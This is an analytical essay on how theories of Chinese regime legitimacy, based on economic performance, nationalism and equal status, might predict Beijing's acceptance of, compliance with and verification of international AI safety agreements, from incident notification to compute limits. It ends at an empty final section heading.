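# What the sources of Chinese regime legitimacy predict about international AI safety commitments

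## Regime legitimacy and the three questions about any agreement

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without competitive national elections. Political scientists often use the idea of regime legitimacy to explain why its rule has lasted. Regime legitimacy is the belief, among the public or among officials, that a government has the right to rule. Researchers have mostly used the idea to explain domestic matters such as protest and the survival of one-party states, but it might also help predict how China's central leadership would respond if another government offered it an AI safety agreement. That response matters because American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and many proposals for making those systems safer need both governments to take part.

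Official statements are a poor guide to what China will agree to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and wrote that pacing it globally would require China's cooperation. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Less than two weeks later the two governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. A forecast based only on the ministry's statement would have missed that agreement. It is also unclear what the ministry was rejecting, since Amodei had also asked Washington to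 keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

A theory of domestic rule might give a steadier basis for prediction. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the Party's first concern is its survival at home, and that this drives its foreign policy. APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a summary of her talk at Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center, lists three pillars that she thinks have supported the Party's legitimacy since the late 1970s: sovereignty, security and development. If she is right, Chinese leaders will judge an AI agreement partly by how it affects those pillars, which change more slowly than the diplomatic mood.

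### What legitimacy is

In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, the political scientist Elizabeth Perry offers a usable test of legitimacy, which is whether people feel morally obliged to accept a government's authority even when they dislike its policies or leaders. Popularity alone is not enough. Someone may approve of the government because wages are rising and see no reason to put up with it once they fall. Fear is not enough either, because a person who obeys only to stay out of prison doesn't accept that the government has a right to rule.

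Habit is harder to classify. The sociologist Max Weber, whose early twentieth-century typology still shapes the debate, counted tradition as a source of legitimacy, but he meant a belief that long-standing customs deserve respect. Obedience out of routine alone, without that belief, falls outside the definition.

Another definition, from the political scientist Juan Linz, is comparative. It treats legitimacy as the belief that the existing institutions, whatever their failings, are better than any others that might replace them. Jinghan Zeng quotes this definition in *The Chinese Communist Party's Capacity to Rule* (2014), a study of how the Party justifies its rule. By this definition, a government can perform badly and stay legitimate as long as the alternatives look worse. This helps explain the Party's constant talk of instability. Zeng thinks such talk increases compliance by playing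 on people's worry about disorder.

Nobody can observe legitimacy directly. Surveys record high support for the Party, but Perry points out that restrictions on speech make it impossible to know for certain whether an authoritarian government's people think it legitimate. Researchers therefore use proxies. *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* (Mayling Birney, 2017) uses trust in leaders, on the grounds that Chinese citizens have little reason to separate the leaders from the system that selects them. That is defensible, but it mixes popularity with legitimacy. The problem matters less for predicting foreign policy, because leaders act on what they believe their legitimacy rests on, whether or not they are right, and they leave evidence of those beliefs in speeches, budgets and campaigns.

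### Zhao's three types

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao offers the most convenient classification of the possible sources of legitimacy in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026). He argues that a state can justify its power in three "ideal-typical" ways, meaning pure forms that real governments mix.

Ideological legitimacy rests on values that the state upholds. Under Mao Zedong these were communism and devotion to Mao. In 2015 Wang Qishan, then the Party's anti-corruption chief, told foreign visitors that the Party's legitimacy "has its source in history". Perry, who quotes him, notes that he did not mention the government's performance. The history he meant is one of revolution and restored sovereignty, so nationalism also counts as a source of ideological legitimacy.

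Procedural legitimacy rests on accepted ways of choosing leaders and making decisions. Zhao's standard example is regular competitive elections, which China lacks at the national level. Zeng broadens the term to include compliance with law and procedure of any kind. By that definition, China has some claim to procedural legitimacy, because the Party introduced retirement ages and term limits for officials after Mao's death. Perry saw this trend reversing under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

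Performance legitimacy rests on what the government delivers, such as rising incomes, order and public safety. The newspaper columnist Alex Lo cites a common example, Xi's campaign against poverty, in *Sources of Chinese political legitimacy*.

The scheme is useful for prediction because each type of legitimacy leads people to expect different things of the state. Zhao (2017) sets out the consequences in *合法性的政治*, an earlier Chinese-language book on the same theory. A public committed to an ideology gives the state great capacity but also raises the risk that it will lead the country in a wrong direction. A public that cares about procedure will accept even a terrible decision if leaders reached it through the recognized procedure. A public that cares about performance treats the state instrumentally, so the state has to keep delivering results.

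Perry objects that this last type isn't legitimacy at all. Weber wanted to know why some governments keep their people's acceptance when things go badly, and support that depends on good results can't explain this. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for AI negotiations. If all of the Party's support depends on results, a serious AI accident or a lost decade of growth would threaten it directly, and its leaders should weigh both risks heavily in any negotiation. If some of that support would last through bad results, they have more room to survive a failure or make an unpopular concession.

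The definition of "performance" also matters. In 2009 Zhao defined it as economic and moral performance and the defence of territory, which leaves almost no room for AI safety. Zeng extends it to all government functions, including crisis management, so his definition clearly covers an AI system that disables a hospital network. The wider definition suits the subject better, but it allows nearly anything a government does to count as performance, so the theory will fit any outcome.

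Procedural legitimacy is probably the least useful source of legitimacy for predicting how China will treat foreign agreements. Birney used a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 places across China, and measured procedures by what respondents had experienced rather than how they felt about them. In rural areas, 18.4 percent said they could help nominate candidates for village elections, and in cities 6.9 percent said the same of neighbourhood elections. Open elections were associated with more trust in neighbourhood leaders, and exposure to corruption with less trust and more willingness to protest. She found no evidence that procedures affected trust in the national government, which signs treaties. Performance and ideology are therefore the sources worth testing.

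### Four kinds of AI agreement

"An AI safety agreement" can mean commitments of very different weight, and a government might welcome some while refusing others.

The least demanding kind of agreement is incident notification, in which each side tells the other when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, major harm. One example is the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up after their September 2026 summit, as Huizhong Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

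Governments can also endorse stated principles. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Shared testing goes further. Before a company releases a new model, testers from more than one country, or testers both sides accept, check it for dangerous abilities such as helping people build biological weapons.

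The most demanding kind of agreement limits training or computing power. A government might promise that no company on its territory will train a model using more than a fixed number of calculations, or that it will report any training run above that number. Either promise sets a compute threshold. Amodei's "global pacing" would need something like this, which neither government has offered so far. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026) that neither side agreed at the September summit to slow anything down.

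### Acceptance, compliance and verification

For each kind of agreement, there are three things to predict: acceptance, compliance and verification. Acceptance means signing or publicly endorsing the commitment. Compliance means doing what it requires afterwards. Verification means other parties checking compliance for themselves. They can do this through on-site inspection, where foreign or international inspectors visit a facility, or through remote monitoring from outside the country, for example by satellite.

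The answers to these three questions can differ for the same government. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The United States had given up its offensive programme before the convention existed, yet in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Forecasting only whether a government will "cooperate" would miss the difference between these two cases.

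The table sets out what each question involves for AI.

| Kind of agreement | Acceptance | Compliance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Agreeing to a channel and to what counts as serious | Reporting promptly, embarrassing cases included | Comparing reports with incidents that outsiders detect themselves |
| Stated principles | Endorsing a sentence in a joint statement | Keeping a person in the decision during real operations | Seeing military software and command procedures |
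| Shared testing before release | Agreeing on the tests and on who runs them | Submitting every model, in the version that companies will release | Letting foreign testers examine the model |
| Limits on training or computing power | Agreeing on a number | Staying under it at every site, secret ones included | Inspecting data centres, or monitoring them remotely |

The closer an agreement is to a bare principle, the easier it is for a government to accept and the less an observer learns from its acceptance. A government gives up almost nothing by promising human control of weapons, because the other side has no practical way to check. Limits on computing power are harder to accept, so an observer learns more when a government accepts them. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident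 enough that the other is restrained too. Without verification, then, a limit might fail even if both governments sincerely wanted it.

### Who decides in China, and who carries it out

The Party's top leaders would decide whether to accept a major agreement. Its highest decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, currently seven men led by Xi. After Mao, the committee's members ran separate portfolios as a collective leadership, but Perry describes power moving back to the paramount leader under Xi. Below them, the Foreign Ministry negotiates, while the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry write and enforce much of the regulation on AI companies.

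Compliance would also depend on people well below the central leadership. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train the models and are the first to know when something goes wrong. Provincial and city governments try to attract data centres and AI firms, and their officials have career interests of their own. Weiss argues that most such actors lack a formal veto but can still cause what happens to differ from what Beijing promises. Local officials game environmental rules to raise growth and win promotion. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, by her account, local officials withheld information about human-to-human transmission from the central government because they feared that panic would disrupt important political meetings.

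That case matters for the least demanding kind of AI agreement, in which governments notify each other of accidents. Beijing cannot notify Washington of an accident that a city government has hidden from Beijing. A legitimacy theory about the top leaders may therefore predict fairly well whether China will accept an agreement but poorly whether it will comply, even if the theory is right about the leaders.

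### From a theory to a prediction

Applying a theory of legitimacy to an agreement requires four steps. An analyst must first identify the source of legitimacy that leaders care about, then what threatens that source, and then whether the agreement would increase or reduce the threat. The last step, which depends on the other three, is to predict how the leaders will behave.

The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel made an argument of this form about China's borders in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005). China had settled seventeen of its twenty-three territorial disputes since 1949, usually receiving less than half of the contested land, which is odd for a government that presents itself as the restorer of national unity. Fravel's explanation is that the regime had weak authority in its frontier regions, where ethnic minorities predominate, and unrest there, such as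 the revolt in Tibet, threatened its control. A border settlement could reduce the threat, because a neighbour might deny support to separatists or affirm Chinese sovereignty in return for land. He therefore expected concessions when the regime felt insecure at home, and he found them clustered in such periods. His "regime insecurity" is broader than lost legitimacy, since it includes armed rebellion, but the same reasoning applies to lost legitimacy.

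The first two steps of Fravel's argument do little to predict whether leaders will compromise with other states, because an older theory, diversionary war, also begins with leaders in trouble at home but concludes that they will pick fights abroad. The theories disagree at the third step, over whether a foreign quarrel or a foreign bargain would make the leaders more secure. Fravel also compares concession with delay, which usually has the fewest drawbacks for leaders, and notes that they can delay by negotiating without offering anything. Beijing's attendance at an AI dialogue is therefore weak evidence that it will accept a limit.

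Someone who thinks the Party's legitimacy depends on performance would ask whether shared testing, for example, is more likely to prevent a disaster or to hold back Chinese companies. They can't predict whether China would agree until they answer that question. Someone who thinks legitimacy depends mainly on national status would ask whether American models face the same tests, and would expect China to refuse if they don't, however useful the tests might be.

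The third step can also make such theories impossible to refute. Zeng argues that economic results affect legitimacy only through people's perceptions, which the government shapes. In the 2008 financial crisis, state media contrasted China's handling with the damage elsewhere, and he thinks the Party emerged with more legitimacy than before. If propaganda can make any event reflect well on the Party, it can do the same for any treaty, and theories based on legitimacy then can't rule out any outcome. The best way to prevent this is to settle the third step in advance from the terms of the agreement, namely who inspects, what China must give up and whether the obligations are equal.

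Even so, leaders can change their minds about what threatens them. In Weiss's example, Beijing at first saw limits on carbon as a threat to growth, but later saw environmental catastrophe as the greater danger to the country's stability. The Party needed growth and stability throughout, so anyone predicting from the sources of its legitimacy alone would have missed this change.

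## The view that economic results and public safety shape what Beijing signs

According to Birney, the conventional wisdom is that the Chinese Communist Party stays in power because it delivers results. If that is right, Chinese leaders should judge an AI agreement mainly by how it would affect incomes, jobs and public safety at home. They would sign agreements that protect those things without requiring China to give up much, and turn down agreements that interfere with them.

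### How the theory works

Yuchao Zhu, a political scientist at the University of Regina, thinks the Party first justified its power partly through the public's acceptance of its revolutionary ideas, according to *Performance Legitimacy*, an article in the student magazine The Politic. Perry counts him and Dingxin Zhao among the scholars who think the regime now survives on post-Mao economic growth and the international influence that came with it.

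In *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* (2015), Hongxing Yang and Dingxin Zhao attribute China's growth to the state's ability to drop policies that turn out to have bad side effects. Most other explanations credit particular policies or institutions, but Yang and Zhao argue that China follows no fixed model. In their view, the state has to change course quickly because its legitimacy depends mainly on results. It can do so because it has a high degree of autonomy, which roughly means that no class or lobby is strong enough to stop it.

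A government whose legitimacy depends on economic results and public safety might reverse a refusal within a few years, as Beijing did on carbon, but it might also abandon a commitment that proves more burdensome than it expected. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect China to accept a useful agreement than to keep it through bad times.

Zhao thinks this is a risky way to rule. In a passage that The Politic quotes, he calls performance legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises", and he expects an immediate political crisis when a government breaks them. Chinese voters can't punish the government for a recession while leaving the political system alone, as voters in a democracy can, so blame for bad results can fall on one-party rule itself. Success doesn't relieve the pressure, because good results keep raising what people expect of the government,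 according to Yang and Zhao, whom Birney quotes.

Scholars inside China have worried about the same thing. In 2005 Long Taijiang and Wang Bangzuo published an article on economic growth and the "political performance trap" of legitimacy. The political scientists Bruce Gilley and Heike Holbig cite it in their analysis of 168 Chinese articles on the Party's right to rule. Gilley and Holbig found that ideology remained a leading strategy for the Party's future legitimacy, alongside stronger institutions and social justice. Most of the articles they cite date from the early and mid-2000s, so many Chinese scholars didn't think growth would be enough even when the economy was growing very fast.

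### Do good results produce support?

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020), from Harvard University's Ash Center, reports the longest independent series of surveys on this question. The series covers eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government was high throughout, at 86.1 percent in 2003 and 93.1 percent in 2016. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level of government in the survey, rose from 43.6 to 70.2 percent.

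Satisfaction rose most among poorer people and people in inland regions, as the theory would predict, because the government of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, had aimed its new welfare programmes at them. Between 2006 and 2011 the share of the population with health insurance rose from 43 percent to 95 percent. When Cunningham and colleagues controlled for each locality's welfare spending, roads and income inequality, the extra gains among poor and inland respondents largely disappeared. That suggests the services themselves raised satisfaction, since propaganda reached the richer regions too.

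This is harder to apply to treaties. The pattern was much stronger for local governments, which provide most services but don't negotiate with Washington. Satisfaction with the central government had little room to rise. It peaked at 95.9 percent in 2009, just after the global financial crisis. That timing fits Zeng's view that the Party can gain from a downturn if it shapes how the public sees the downturn.

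Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reviews the wider survey evidence and finds that growth in a person's own income is a particularly important driver of expressed support for the Party. He says "expressed" because people may not tell a stranger what they think of their rulers. He quotes the economist Yasheng Huang's warning that some Chinese respondents treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

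Researchers have tried to get around this with list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports one run online in 2018 with 1,602 people. One randomly chosen group saw a list of four kinds of people (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police) and said how many of them they trusted. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. If someone in the second group answers "three", researchers can't tell whether that person trusts the government.

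The researchers can still work out an answer for the whole group. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should trust about the same number of the original four items on average, and any difference between the averages should come from the added item. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.9, the researchers would estimate that 80 percent of people trust the central government. A count of five would reveal that a person trusts the central government, so the list presumably includes drug users because few people would say they trust them.

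By this method, 76.7 percent of Nicholson and Huang's respondents trusted the central government, compared with 90.4 percent when asked directly. Truex describes a larger drop in an experiment by Carter, Carter and Schick, who ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. Support for Xi Jinping was about 95 percent in direct answers but only 65 to 70 percent by the list method. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell from more than 80 percent to just over half. The share who would stay away from protests out of fear rose from 8 percent in direct answers to nearly 40 percent by the list method. Even the lower support figures may be too high, because people who worry about online surveillance might also hold back when giving a count.

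Other list experiments have found much smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang cite one that Wenfang Tang ran in face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, which found distrust of the central government only 4 points higher than direct questions did. But interviewers in such surveys have seen respondents count off items on their fingers, which spoils the anonymity. Online surveys, meanwhile, reach too many young, urban and educated people. Truex concludes that the Party has broad support but not the near-unanimous support it often claims, and that nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a sound way of asking.

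Lower support could make the performance theory either more or less useful. A leader with 65 percent support is closer to trouble than one with 95 percent, so he should worry more about results. But if fear keeps four in ten people from protesting, repression can partly compensate for lost support, and a bad year needn't produce the immediate crisis that Zhao expects.

Nicholson and Huang ran their survey just after China removed the presidential term limit, and they also asked about the removal. Among respondents who took a side, 59.6 percent openly supported it, but the list estimate was 22.6 points lower, at 37 percent. So most people seem to have trusted the central government without backing one of its biggest decisions. That looks closer to legitimacy in Perry's sense and is hard to explain by results alone.

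### Tradition, rules and the turn to legality

In Birney's 2012 survey, people who knew about the central government's social programmes trusted national leaders more, as the performance theory would predict. The survey suggests that traditional values may also sustain support. Birney combined answers about obedience, family custom and making one's parents proud into an index. On a scale from zero to three, predicted trust in central leaders rose from 2.27 for people at the bottom of the index to 2.88 for people at the top. This source of support may be shrinking, because younger people trusted leaders less at every level, even after she allowed for their education and values.

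Her finding that procedures affect trust in local leaders also has implications for higher officials. Twenty-three percent of respondents reported some exposure to corruption, nearly all of it local. This exposure reduced trust in provincial leaders about half as much as trust in neighbourhood leaders, although most people never deal with provincial officials. People can evidently blame higher officials for local misconduct, so a city government that covers up a dangerous AI system might damage trust in officials well above it.

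In *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy*, Lizzi Lee interviews Taisu Zhang, a Yale law professor who thinks the Party can no longer rely on growth and is experimenting with replacements. Most of these also depend on growth. Welfare programmes cost money, and Chinese nationalism is now mostly about military, industrial and technological strength, so he thinks it weakens quickly when the economy does.

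The cheaper replacement is legality, which Zhang defines as government according to written rules. He distinguishes this from the rule of law because no rule binds the central leadership. Since 2014 Beijing has raised judges' pay and given local courts more power over land seizures by local governments, so the law now constrains officials below the top. In experiments, Zhang and political scientists at Stanford found that enforcing written rules raised approval of the government in China, even when the highest leaders remained unchecked.

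Birney found no effect of procedures on trust in national leaders, which seems to conflict with the Zhang team's finding. But she measured people's experience of local government, while Zhang's team tested people's reactions to enforcement itself, so both could be right. If Zhang's team is right, an AI agreement becomes more attractive to Beijing when Beijing can turn the terms into written rules for companies and local officials, and less attractive when the terms would bind the central leadership or let outsiders judge it.

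### Support while growth slows

A weaker economy ought to be the best test of Zhao's warning. Cheng (2026) reported in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* that unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students reached 18.9 percent in August 2026, matching the highest figure since the government adopted its current method in 2024. Part of that was seasonal, since new graduates start looking for work in the summer. In October the rate was still 17.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for people aged 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), a Chinese news item on the official data.

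Many people also seem to have stopped believing that the economy treats them fairly. In surveys in 2004, 2009 and 2014, more than six in ten respondents agreed that "effort is always rewarded" in China. In 2023 only 28.3 percent did, according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy*. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese Lose Confidence in Meritocracy as Path to Greater Wealth* (2024) reported that respondents in 2023 named unequal opportunity as the main reason people are poor, while earlier respondents had named lack of ability.

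Some of that change may come from the way researchers asked. The South China Morning Post notes that the earlier surveys used in-person interviews, while the 2023 ones went out through Alipay, a payment app. People may be franker with an app than with an interviewer. But the fall of more than thirty points is larger than most of the gaps that list experiments have found on far more sensitive questions, so the new method probably doesn't explain all of it.

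A phone survey of 1,002 adults in the spring of 2025 found much more optimism. Dong, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* that 84 percent thought the economy was doing well and 61 percent thought it had improved over the past year. The results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can think the national economy is strong and also think that its rewards go to the wrong people. The phone respondents were also speaking to a live interviewer, which may have made them less willing to criticize the economy.

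Truex thinks that people are increasingly dissatisfied with the economy and its fairness, but that the Party's support is deep enough to give it some leeway in a crisis. Very high youth unemployment has so far not produced the collapse that Zhao's warning implies. This may be because most workers over thirty still have jobs, so the Party hasn't yet broken its promises to enough people, or because its support never depended on results as heavily as the theory claims.

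Survey evidence also suggests that people will put other things ahead of the economy. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) describes a survey of 2,506 people conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents said they would back retaliation if Washington escalated tariffs or imposed new export sanctions, even if retaliating harmed China's economy. Sacrifices are easy to promise in a survey, but leaders who read such results might conclude that a humiliating agreement would lose them more support than an economically damaging dispute, which a purely economic theory would not predict.

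### What AI promises and what it threatens

AI could help or hinder the Party in keeping its economic promises. The government wants to create more than 12 million new urban jobs in 2026. *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, describes an effort to use AI to create jobs while dealing with its effects on employment. Those aims may conflict. If AI systems take over junior office work, they will mostly displace people in their twenties, who already face the worst job market. Dong and colleagues found that respondents with degrees were especially likely to name youth unemployment as the main influence on the economy.

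Public safety is also part of the state's performance. *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (2021), a survey study in *The China Quarterly*, found that people thought the state was falling short on pollution control, so they judge it on more than growth.

The younger respondents in *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* were also more doubtful about heavy state intervention in the economy, so their support might be hard to win back if they lose work to AI.

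Governments can gain support by handling a danger well. Trust in the Chinese government rose between February and May 2020, after it brought the first COVID-19 outbreaks under control, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Breakthrough Research Shows Growing Public Satisfaction with Chinese Government*. Trust rose similarly in Canada, so the effect is not limited to one-party states. Chinese leaders could reasonably expect the same credit for protecting people from an AI system that attacked banks or hospitals.

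A government that needs visible results has a stronger motive to respond well to an AI accident than to prevent one. Everyone knew about COVID-19, but nobody would notice an AI disaster that careful testing had prevented, even though workers and investors would notice if the testing delayed a product. This weakens the argument that performance legitimacy makes Beijing a natural partner on AI safety.

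What Beijing signs also depends on whether it needs foreign help. It can discourage layoffs or censor AI-generated rumours on its own, so the threats to jobs and order mostly predict domestic regulation. An agreement with Washington is useful when the danger crosses borders, for example if criminals used an American model to attack Chinese power stations.

### What the theory predicts for each kind of agreement

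Incident notification should be the easiest kind of agreement for Beijing to accept. An American warning about a model that had helped someone attack a power grid would give Chinese engineers time to protect their own grid, without slowing economic growth. But Beijing would probably comply unevenly, reporting quickly when a foreign attacker or a foreign model is to blame, and slowly or not at all when a Chinese agency is at fault. It would probably also prefer a confidential channel, since a private admission does less damage to its reputation at home than a public one.

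The theory predicts little about whether Beijing will endorse stated principles, since a sentence about human control of weapons would create no jobs and prevent few domestic accidents.

Shared testing could benefit Beijing because Chinese regulators would learn about dangers that American testers had already found. The theory predicts that Beijing will accept tests if they are quick and cover a short list of catastrophic dangers, and will grow more reluctant as they delay releases or expose commercial secrets. It does not predict that Beijing will reject testers merely because they are foreign. If Beijing wanted the results of fast, cheap tests but refused the tests because foreigners would run them, that would count against the performance view and favour an explanation based on status or secrecy.

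Limits on training or computing power should meet the most resistance, but how much depends on the terms. A compute threshold restricts the training of new models but lets companies keep selling existing ones. A threshold well above anything Chinese companies can afford would have little effect on them for a while, and might restrict American companies first. A limit on the use of AI in factories and offices would slow growth directly, and the theory predicts that Beijing would refuse it. High unemployment need not change this, because Beijing can protect jobs through its own rules without giving another government a say. Beijing would be most likely to accept a limit if its leaders came to see uncontrolled AI as a bigger danger to growth and order than the limit itself.

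Even then, a recession would strain compliance. Leaders who need growth this year have a reason to overlook a data centre that breaks the limit, and provincial officials have a reason to hide it from them. On verification, the theory predicts that Beijing would want to check American companies, because if only China held back, it would lose growth and gain little safety. The theory also predicts that Beijing would accept checks in return if they are cheap and don't slow companies down.

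### A serious AI accident inside China

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent controls the electricity supply for a province. During a heatwave it misjudges demand, cuts off a large city for two days and leaves hospitals without power. Several hundred people die.

The company's engineers learn the cause first. They tell the grid's managers, who tell the city government, and everyone along the way has a motive to delay, as local officials did early in the COVID-19 outbreak. Yang and Zhao's argument suggests that policy would change rapidly once Beijing knew. The leadership could punish the company, order tests of every AI system that controls essential services and write the new requirements into law. If the next heatwave passed safely, it could take the credit. After responding this way, it would probably be more interested in shared testing, because it would want to know what foreign testers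 had learned about similar systems.

But the danger Zhao warns of gives the same leaders a motive to hide what happened. They have promised safety, and an honest investigation might show that a ministry approved the system or ignored complaints about it. Beijing has withheld unwelcome results before. Dong and colleagues note that when youth unemployment rose quickly in 2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure and later brought it back with students left out.

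*The Sichuan Earthquake and the Heavenly Mandate* (Schneider and Hwang, 2014) describes how state and non-state voices turned the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan province into an argument for China's model of development, with the Party's leadership as one of the decisive factors. The state accepted public mourning for the dead but, according to *For whom the bell tolls*, a study of the mourning, forbade parents whose children had died in collapsed schools to mourn at the anniversaries. Those parents could blame officials for building the schools badly, though not for the earthquake itself.

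The blackout is more like the schools than the earthquake, because people built the system and officials let it run. But officials could easily blame a private company, and even more easily a foreign supplier. The theory can therefore make a usable prediction if the forecaster asks beforehand who would get the blame. Beijing would be open about the cause when the public already knows it and the fault lies outside the state, and would conceal it when few people know it and the fault leads back to officials.

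Beijing could also conceal the cause of an accident and still tighten its rules. Everyone in the city would know about the blackout, but only a few people would know that software had caused it. Hiding the cause would be difficult if the same system ran in other countries, or if the company had already warned foreign customers. Otherwise, Beijing might quietly order every grid operator in China to fix the fault while telling Washington that a heatwave had caused the blackout.

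## The view that status and equal treatment shape what Beijing signs

The Carter Center's respondents put retaliation ahead of the economy, which fits the view of scholars who stress nationalism and ideology. These scholars think much of the Party's claim to rule rests on having made China a country that others must treat as an equal, so people judge the government partly by how foreigners treat it. If they are right, Beijing cares about the standing an AI agreement gives China as well as its practical effects, and might turn down a useful agreement that made China the junior partner.

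### Rebuilding a claim to rule after 1989

In June 1989 the army killed at least several hundred people while suppressing protests in Beijing, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe later that year. The Party could no longer count on revolutionary ideas to justify its power. It responded by pursuing faster growth and starting a patriotic education campaign, which taught children about the "century of humiliation" between the First Opium War and 1949, when foreign powers took territory and trading privileges from China by force. The Party says it ended this period. Its credit for that doesn't depend on how the economy does in any one year, although a long slump would hurt it too if Taisu Zhang is right about nationalism.

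In *Reclaiming Legitimacy in China* (2010), Holbig and Gilley, who analysed Chinese articles on legitimacy, describe a party that kept trying new ways to justify itself, including economic performance, nationalism, ideology, culture and better governance. Over the 2000s they saw its emphasis move from growth and nationalism towards ideology and institutions. This shift complicates the status view, because it means the Party was trying to rely less on nationalism. But the newer ideology holds that China has found its own path to modernity, which is easier to believe when other governments treat that path as respectable. Xi has since put nationalism back at the centre by making the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" his main slogan.

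### How concern for image can lead to costly agreements

The best-developed account of how status affects what China signs is *Social States* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Johnston asks why China joined several security institutions between 1980 and 2000 that could limit its military power. The usual explanations are that other states paid China to join or threatened it. Johnston argues that contact with other diplomats can also change what a state does, in three ways. Newcomers copy the procedures and vocabulary of existing members because they don't yet know how to behave, which he calls mimicking. Some diplomats are persuaded by the institution's arguments. The third process, social influence, matters most for status, and it occurs when a state goes along with a group to win praise or avoid criticism, whether or not its officials agree.

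Social influence gets stronger as a negotiation goes on, because each state that accepts the draft makes the remaining holdouts more conspicuous and refusal more damaging to their reputations. Johnston would therefore expect China to give way when it is nearly alone, even without a large payment or threat, and its officials to talk about China's image when they explain why. His best-known case is the 1996 nuclear test ban.

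China's record on landmines shows both the effect and its limits. Despite having one of the world's largest stockpiles, China accepted a 1996 protocol that restricted mines and outlawed anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors can't find. It used a provision that let it delay some of the requirements for nine years. It never joined the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States and Russia stayed out too, so refusing did not isolate China. If AI works the same way, the pressure on Beijing to accept a limit depends heavily on Washington, because China would lose little standing by rejecting a limit that the United States had also rejected.

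### From foreign praise to approval at home

Johnston's theory mostly concerns officials, and it could be right even if the Chinese public never heard of the agreements. It bears on regime legitimacy only if foreign governments show China respect, for instance by joining something it proposes, and state media report this at home. The public must then believe the reports and credit the Party, not just Chinese engineers.

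The early steps are easy to document. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling it a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by Xi, and reported that Kazakhstan's president appreciated China's leadership. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted the head of a Brussels-based digital association and a BMW representative who was impressed by Chinese models, then dismissed The Economist's warning about Chinese open-source AI as a smear. But both articles are in English, so they are better evidence of the image Beijing wants abroad than of what Chinese readers saw.

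The evidence that people at home then give the Party credit is thinner. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, comes closest to testing this. It reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents approved more of the government when it reminded them of the injustices China had suffered at foreign hands. They also approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. This suggests that the Party can gain from standing up for China in words alone. The experiments don't show that foreign praise, such as the Kazakh president's praise for an AI organization, improves the Party's standing in China.

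The opposite danger is seeming to yield to foreigners. In 1919 the victors of the First World War gave Germany's former rights in Shandong province to Japan. Students in Beijing protested against their own government's weakness, the protests spread, and the Chinese delegation refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles. Several leaders of the movement founded the Communist Party two years later. Party leaders know from this history that a humiliating treaty can turn nationalists against the government that accepts it.

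Chinese leaders can reduce the risk of public disapproval when they back down. Weiss and Dafoe found that people disapproved when the government made an explicit threat and then did nothing, but that approval rose when it justified restraint now by promising success later. Kai Quek and Johnston tested other justifications in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), using an imagined crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. Respondents were more willing to accept a climbdown if the United Nations had mediated. If the same holds for AI, Beijing could accept a limit from a UN body more easily than the same limit demanded by Washington. Few people feel as strongly about compute thresholds as about islands, so a concession on AI may draw little disapproval unless state media make it a matter of national pride.

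### Equality in China's AI diplomacy

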